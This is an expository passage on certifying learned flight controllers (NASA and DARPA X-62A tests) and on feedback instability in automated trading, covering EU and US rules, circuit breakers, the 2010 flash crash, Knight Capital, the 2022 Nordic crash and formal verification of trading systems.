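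Both agencies have been waiting for a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. It describes a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning. In 2024, EASA described the work as unfinished. Drafts limited the first edition to supervised learning with fixed weights, so it would not settle how to approve a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Applicants should confirm the standard's publication status and scope before basing a certification plan on it.

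### Flight tests of learned controllers

In the 2000s, NASA tested a neural network on a research aircraft, a modified F-15 fighter. The network kept learning in flight and added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. With one tail surface frozen to imitate damage, the network generally improved the aircraft's pitch response. In roll, however, pilots experienced a tendency towards *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. A test without a pilot at the controls could have missed this tendency.

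A more recent series of test flights used the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, networks trained partly by reinforcement learning took the place of the pilot. The team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour.

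The team practised defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, before letting the aircraft approach nose to nose. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time, and DARPA reports that they never had to during the dogfights. The X-62A also automatically disconnects an experimental controller when the aircraft exceeds set limits. The networks chose the manoeuvres, while conventional control software moved the control surfaces and kept the aircraft stable. The tests show that a learned policy can fly demanding manoeuvres on top of a trusted control system, but they provide little evidence about a network that has to stabilise the aircraft itself. There were also only 21 flights. Even if none had needed an intervention, the team could claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights would need one.

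## Automated trading: tests, order limits and shutdown instead of proofs

Financial regulators require trading firms to test their algorithms, limit their orders and be able to switch everything off. They don't set damping ratios or stability margins, and firms have no model of their market that stays valid long enough to support a stability proof.

### Orders that move the price they react to

A trading algorithm reads prices and sends orders. Large orders to sell push the price down, and the algorithm then reads the lower price. Suppose an algorithm sells after a fall and buys after a rise, and its orders move the price by a fraction g of the previous move. If dₖ is the price change in round k and eₖ is the part that news causes, then

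dₖ₊₁ = g·dₖ + eₖ₊₁

Bad news that lowers the price by 1% causes further falls of g, g² and g³ per cent, and so on. If g = 0.6, the falls shrink and the price ends up 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5% lower, but if g = 1 they never shrink. An algorithm that trades against each move has a negative g, so the loop settles only if g is between −1 and 1. Settling here means that the price stops moving at whatever level it has reached, since the model contains no correct price to return to.

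Now a second firm starts a similar algorithm, also with g = 0.6. Both react to the whole price move, so their effects add up to 1.2. The 1% fall leads to falls of 1.2%, 1.44% and 1.73%, and after ten rounds the total fall is about 32%. Each firm could have proved that the market settles if nobody else reacts to prices. To prove that it still settles when others react too, a firm with g = 0.6 has to assume that everyone else's reactions add up to less than 0.4. It cannot check this, because its rivals keep their algorithms secret.

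Even the firm's own g changes with market conditions. It depends on how much the algorithm trades after a price move and on how far that trade moves the price. If the algorithm sells 3,000 contracts after a 1% fall, and each 1,000 contracts sold lowers the price by 0.1%, g is 0.3. In a panic, other traders withdraw their offers to buy, so selling 1,000 contracts may lower the price by 0.4%. The same algorithm then has a g of 1.2 and can destabilise the market on its own, with no change to its weights.

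Fixed limits can still contain the fall. Suppose each of the two firms with g = 0.6 may move the price by at most 0.1% per round and must stop after ten rounds. After the initial 1% fall, both sell up to their caps, and the price falls by another 0.2% per round. The loop is still unstable, since each firm would sell more without its cap. But both must stop after ten rounds, when the price is down 3% instead of 32%. Real caps are set in contracts or euros rather than price moves, so the fall can be larger in a thin market.

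### How close real markets are to instability

Researchers have tried to estimate how strongly markets react to themselves by using the *Hawkes process*, a model that seismologists also use for aftershocks. It treats each price change as an event that makes further events more likely for a while:

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

Here λ is the expected number of events per second, μ is the rate due to outside causes such as news, the tᵢ are the times of earlier events, and φ describes how the influence of each event fades. The area under φ is the *branching ratio* n, the average number of events that one event triggers directly. One outside event leads to 1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n) events in all, the same sum as for g. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) estimates n at about 0.80 for market data from CME, the Chicago derivatives exchange, so each outside event leads to about five events on average,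 including itself. If n is below 1 and outside causes arrive at a steady rate, n is also the share of events that earlier events triggered.

The branching ratio n resembles g but measures something else. In its simplest form it counts price changes regardless of their size or direction, so buying that follows a wave of selling raises n even if it steadies the price. A high n indicates a reactive market, though not necessarily one about to crash.

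Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, applied the model to the E-mini, a heavily traded future on the S&P 500 share index. They estimated that outside information caused 70% of its price changes in 1998 but less than 30% from 2007, so n rose from 0.3 to above 0.7. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, found that n stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. They attributed the difference to the earlier study's windows of up to 30 minutes, which were too short to capture slow reactions. To test this, they applied the earlier method to a simulated market in which n stayed at exactly 1 while reactions became faster over the years. The resulting estimates were below 1 and rose over time, much like the published ones. On this account, automation made the market react faster but not more strongly.

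Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, replied that long windows cause the opposite error. If the flow of news changes within a window, events in the busy stretches appear to trigger one another. They simulated events that did not influence each other, with a background rate that shifted between regimes, and still estimated n to be near 1. They maintained their estimates of 0.7 to 0.8.

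Later studies with Sornette as a co-author also put n below 1. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) strongly rejects a value of 1 for the markets it examined. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) calculates that assuming a constant rate of outside events can inflate n by up to 0.3 when the window covers several days. It also finds higher values at times of day when automated decisions appear to dominate. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) estimates n at 0.75 for Bitcoin and quotes earlier figures of 0.4 to 0.7 for commodities such as sugar and wheat.

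The data can also be misleading. The combined price feed for US shares merges quotes that arrive from more than a dozen exchanges with slightly different delays, so one price move often appears as two moves within a millisecond. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, found that in shares whose buying and selling prices nearly always differ by one cent, about half the recorded changes were artefacts of this kind. Even with clean data, the total n depends on how the researcher models the background rate. Lee therefore recommends reporting only the triggering that occurs within one second and within ten seconds.

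An average may be the wrong measure of crash risk. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) simulates records in which n was 0.65 except during a short episode at 1.35. Fitting a model with constant n to these records typically gave 0.96, as if the system had always been just below the limit. Sornette's method can detect and date such episodes if they contain enough events, but he demonstrates it on simulations and a disease outbreak, not on a market.

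*Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, another 2026 paper, describes the dispute as more than a decade old. The dispute matters for proofs because a firm needs to know how much stability margin the rest of the market leaves it. There may be some if n is 0.75, but there is none if n is 1. Even an exact value of n would not give the firm the figure it needs, because its proof depends on g.

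### What the EU requires of trading firms

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), known as RTS 6, is the EU's detailed rule and supplements MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, its development and testing methods must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, still works in stressed markets and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The last condition is the closest to a stability requirement, but the regulation gives no measure of disorderly trading.

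*Conformance tests* check that the algorithm handles the exchange's data correctly and interacts as intended with its matching system, which pairs buyers with sellers. Firms must test the algorithm's behaviour in an environment separate from live trading. This protects the market but can remove the feedback that the test should examine. Recorded prices do not react to the algorithm's orders, so g is zero in every run that replays them. A simulator with artificial traders restores the feedback, but the result then depends on how those traders behave.

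Once a year, the firm must also run *stress tests* with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. These tests show whether the computers can handle the load, but they provide little evidence about feedback, since a loop with g = 1.2 doubles its price moves in four rounds.

During live trading, RTS 6 relies on automatic controls. The table also gives their likely effect on an unstable loop.

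| Control | What it does | Effect on an unstable loop |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range | Stops the firm from trading at extreme prices |
| Maximum order value and volume | Blocks unusually large orders | Limits each step, but not the number of steps |
| Message limit | Caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends | Slows the loop |
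| Execution throttle | Disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee re-enables it | Ends the firm's part in the loop |
| Market and credit risk limits | Block orders that threaten the firm's own risk thresholds | Limit the firm's total exposure |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Stops further trades from those orders, but leaves existing holdings |

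Shutting down an algorithm can also cause harm. When a large market maker withdraws, everyone else's orders move the price further, which raises their g. Firms must therefore be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly conditions, but the rule gives no method for demonstrating this.

Staff must watch for disorderly trading in real time, and the rule allows five seconds for an alert. In the CME data, the influence of an event faded on a timescale of about 167 microseconds, roughly 30,000 times shorter, so the automatic limits have to work before anyone sees the alert.

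No outside body certifies the algorithm. Each year, the firm's risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors examine the report and senior management approves it. The firm must correct any deficiencies, and supervisors can inspect its documentation.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains what ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects under these rules. It is not binding, but national supervisors may use it in inspections. Firms must have *hard blocks*, which traders cannot override on their own, and not just *soft blocks*, which warn a trader. If an algorithm splits a large order into many small ones, the firm should check their running total as well as each small order, so that a faulty algorithm cannot keep selling through small orders that each pass the check.

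The briefing lists it as good practice to consider a new test after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Firms that use neural networks or reinforcement learning to generate trading signals should allow for the full range of those signals when they set their limits.

ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, for a firm to measure how its own orders affect the market during the day and to adjust the limits to match. For the algorithm whose g rose from 0.3 to 1.2 in a thin market, this could mean cutting the maximum order to a quarter of its normal size. The firm would not learn from this measurement how much other firms' algorithms add to the effect.

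According to ESMA, the AI Act does not currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, though the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year. The Act's robustness requirements for high-risk systems therefore do not apply to a neural network merely because it is used for trading.

### The United States, the United Kingdom and the exchanges

In the United States, the main control on brokers is the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. According to Mondaq's summary, brokers with direct access to an exchange need controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule's stated aims, as quoted by the law firm Seward & Kissel, include "the stability of the financial system". Stability here means that firms and markets keep functioning, and the rule does not require a feedback analysis.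 The futures regulator, the CFTC, proposed detailed requirements for algorithmic traders in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. Since 2018, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has also expected banks to keep an inventory of their algorithms, have them tested and approved, and make named senior managers responsible for them. Britain has been replacing inherited EU rules, so a firm should check the current rulebook. None of these texts requires a stability proof.

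*Circuit breakers* are the only one of these controls that acts on the whole market. US exchanges stop trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. At 20% they close for the day. The 7% and 13% pauses do not apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. A separate system sets a band around each share's recent average price and pauses trading in that share for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. It replaced a simpler rule introduced after the 2010 crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) described that rule as a five-minute pause after a 10% price move within five minutes. EU law also requires exchanges to be able to halt trading, but the exchanges choose their own thresholds.

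A pause interrupts the feedback whichever algorithms are causing it, and gives buyers time to return. It doesn't change how the algorithms react, so the fall can resume afterwards. A pause in one market can also cause confusion in others. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and traders had trouble valuing funds when the shares those funds held were not trading.

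### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official account by CFTC and SEC staff, concluded that an algorithm selling 75,000 E-mini contracts for a large investor had triggered the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm's rule was to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

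High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and soon resold them to one another. In the worst 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to official figures quoted in the trade publication FOW (*Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*). At the peak, Filimonov and Sornette counted 194 price changes in one second, compared with an average of 1.5 per second in 2008.

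The algorithm's own sales could therefore cause it to sell more. Suppose each contract it sells leads to m contracts of trading within the same minute, including its own sale. The algorithm then sells 0.09·m contracts in response in the next minute. If m is more than about 11, 0.09·m exceeds 1 and the selling grows without any outside cause. This is a possible mechanism and not a reconstruction of the crash, because the official figures do not show how much of the trading the algorithm set off.

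A stability proof that treated volume as an outside input would have succeeded for this algorithm, because its sales stay at 9% of whatever volume it receives. A proof that included other traders' reactions would have required a model of them, which nobody had. But the short calculation above needs no such model, and the designers could have learned from it not to rely on volume alone. A minimum price would have been a simple safeguard.

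An automatic five-second pause at CME interrupted the fall. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. The explanation for the crash remains disputed, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry were unconvinced by it. In 2016, Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with orders he did not intend to execute, including on the day of the crash.

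### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC found that on 1 August 2012 the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. By the time Knight stopped it 45 minutes later, the firm had bought a net $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short a net $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million.

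The router should have stopped sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (Feldman) explains that a technician had not copied new code to one of the servers. The old code on that server contained a feature that counted filled orders, but Knight had moved this feature earlier in the code and never retested it. In control terms, the router had lost its measurement of filled orders, so it kept sending more.

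A stability proof for the new code would not have covered the server that ran the old code. A proof that the small orders never add up to more than the customer's order could have helped, because this property is simple. A program can enforce the same property by comparing the two totals before any order leaves the firm. Advisor.ca lists the lack of such a comparison among the SEC's charges, and reports that before the market opened, the router had generated emails that identified an error.

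Knight also lacked an effective limit on its total exposure. If its holdings grew steadily, they passed $100 million after about 40 seconds. If losses were proportional to holdings, a hard stop at that point would have kept the loss to around $7 million. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013 in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### The Nordic crash of 2 May 2022

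Two regulators fined the London trading arm of Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 for failures that contributed to this crash. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that a trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units, which created an order worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it and passed the other $189 billion to an algorithm that sold in portions. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

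The trader saw a long list of warnings but could dismiss it without reading to the end. No hard block rejected the whole order, although the rules already required limits on order size.

No proof about the algorithm would have prevented the sale, because the algorithm worked as designed and the instruction it was given was wrong. The incident led ESMA and national supervisors to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had such controls but set and managed them in different ways, not always robustly. That review is why the 2026 briefing insists on blocks that traders cannot override.

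### What researchers have proved about trading systems

Formal verification is used in finance, mostly for software with exact rules. Passmore and Ignatovich describe how to check the logic of trading venues in *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017). Their company did a case study of a private venue run by the bank UBS, based on its public description, and found that the venue's rules could rank orders in a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Which customer traded first could then depend on the sequence in which the computer compared the orders.

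Garg and Sarswat (2022), in *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges*, proved that three natural properties fully determine how an exchange must match a stream of orders. They produced a matching program with a machine-checked proof and used it to build a checker for exchanges' trading records. Such a proof shows that the exchange treats each order correctly, but not that the price settles, because an exchange can match every order correctly throughout a crash.

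Control engineers have also proved results about trading rules. Barmish and Primbs (2016), in *On a New Paradigm for Stock Trading Via a Model-Free Feedback Controller*, study a rule with two halves. One half starts with an investment of I₀ and adds K dollars for every dollar it gains. The other does the same with a bet on falling prices. If the price moves smoothly from p₀ to p, the total profit is

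(I₀/K)·[(p/p₀)ᴷ + (p/p₀)⁻ᴷ − 2]

which is never negative. With I₀ = $10,000 and K = 4, a 10% rise earns $368 and a 10% fall earns $451. For a standard model of random prices with an upward or downward trend, the expected profit is also positive, even if the trader does not know the direction of the trend.

The theorem assumes that the trader adjusts the investments continuously and pays no costs. If the price jumps up by 10% and then straight back, the same rule loses $727. The theorem also assumes that the trader's orders do not affect the price (g = 0), so its profit result applies only to a market without the feedback that causes crashes.

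Economists have analysed models that do include this feedback. In Brock and Hommes's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Routes to Chaos in a Simple Asset Pricing Model* (1998), some traders expect the price to return to its fundamental value and others expect any deviation to grow by a factor b. If interest rates are close to zero and a share s of traders follow the trend, each round multiplies the deviation by about s·b. With b = 1.5, the price is stable as long as fewer than two-thirds of traders follow the trend. But researching the fundamental value costs money, and s grows as traders become readier to switch to the cheaper trend-following rule. The proof assumes that traders choose between these two known rules, while real traders have many more.

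For a learned trading algorithm, a verifier could still prove something narrower and useful, such as that the network never sells more than 3,000 contracts after a 1% fall, whatever its other inputs are. Multiplying that maximum by a cautious estimate of how far each contract sold moves the price gives an upper bound on the firm's own g. Although the bound does not show that the market is stable, the firm can use it to work out how thin trading can become before its algorithm is a danger by itself, and therefore when to reduce its limits or stop.
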